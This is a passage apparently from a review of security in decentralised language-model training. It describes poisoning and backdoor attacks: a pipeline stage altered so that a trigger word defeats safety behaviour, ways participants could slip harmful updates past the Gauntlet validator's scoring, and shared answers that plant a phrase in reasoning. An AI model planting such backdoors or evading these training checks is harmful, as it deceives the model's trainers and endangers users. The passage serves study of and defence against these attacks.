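Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated learning platforms and simulators from companies and universities, and listed no defence against poisoning for 11 of them. The other three, IBM's platform, Alibaba's and Flower, offer Krum or similar aggregation rules. These figures may understate the protection available, because 12 of the 14 support differential privacy, which usually involves clipping each update before adding noise. An operator who turns it on for privacy may therefore also limit oversized updates.

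### Language models trained by strangers

The argument that attackers are rare is weakest for open networks that train language models over the internet. Anyone with suitable hardware can join, so an attacker doesn't have to hack a phone or a bank. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes one such network, which trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. A checking system called Gauntlet scored participants, and each round combined pseudo-gradients from the 15 with the highest scores.

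*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the use of Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters. A machine called the validator decides whose pseudo-gradients count in each round. It checks several things:

- **Availability and synchronisation.** Quick tests on every participant show whether it is responding and whether its copy of the model is up to date.
- **Quality.** The validator measures how much a pseudo-gradient lowers the model's loss on a small sample of text. It also compares the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text, to check that the participant trained on its assigned share.
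- **Size.** The system rescales pseudo-gradients relative to their median length, so that nobody can dominate the aggregate by sending an enormous one.

The quality test should also catch a simple sign flip, because reversing a useful pseudo-gradient normally raises the loss. But to save time, the validator tests only some participants each round and keeps a running ranking of them. A participant with a good record might therefore get a harmful contribution through in a round when the validator doesn't test it, though the size limit would restrict the damage.

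Each accepted participant still has far more influence than one phone among 5,000. If 15 contributions count equally, each makes up 6.7 per cent of the aggregate, compared with 0.02 per cent for the phone. Participants are selected by score, so an attacker who keeps a high score can take part round after round. A backdoor that leaves the loss on ordinary text unchanged might not lower that score. The validator also has much of the power of a central server, and a dishonest validator could choose whose work to include.

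The published results provide more evidence about participants' effort than about security. In the first half of its run, the 1.2-billion-parameter model learned faster per round than a conventionally trained model used for comparison. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* suggests that the rewards led participants to process more data. Simulations tested whether participants who trained on more data got higher ratings, and whether those whose models had drifted from the shared one lost influence. Neither test involved a forged gradient designed to pass the checks.

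Other networks divide the model among their participants. In *Agora* (2026), a system for open training over the internet, nobody ever has the whole model. Participants pass intermediate results to one another, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. A malicious participant can change its own part of the model directly, without sending a pseudo-gradient that a filter could inspect.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on post-training, the further training that adapts a finished language model to a particular use. They split a one-billion-parameter model into four stages of four layers each and trained it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled only the second stage and saw neither the users' text nor the model's answers. Before training began, the attacker prepared a version of that stage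 that made the model answer dangerous requests containing a trigger word. It then added the change to the real model in small steps.

The trigger reduced the share of safe responses to dangerous requests from 80 to 6 per cent. The model's loss on finance conversations barely changed, so a check on overall quality would probably have missed the attack. By contrast, Ersoy and colleagues note that monitoring the loss can easily reveal an earlier attack in which a participant flipped the signs of the values it passed on.

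In an experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, further safety training did not remove the backdoor, which still worked on more than 60 per cent of dangerous requests. When the attacker made the whole change at the start, the same safety training erased it. The experiment used one small model and one finance dataset, and the attacker knew the original model and how it was divided. The researchers did not test any method of detecting the attack during training.

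Checks on quality can also fail when participants exchange text instead of gradients. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied reinforcement learning in which several machines answer the same kinds of question, share their answers and learn from those that score well. One machine in four was malicious and sent correct answers with an unwanted phrase in the reasoning. These answers received full marks because the scoring covered only the format and the final answer. After about 40 training steps, the honest models inserted the phrase almost every time.

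Blagoev and colleagues proposed two defences. One checks whether the shared model would plausibly have produced an answer, and the other uses a second language model to judge it. Together, the defences stopped every attack except one, in which the malicious machine sent correct but needlessly long answers to make the finished model more expensive to run. The researchers suggest limiting answer length in that case, but the right limit depends on the task.
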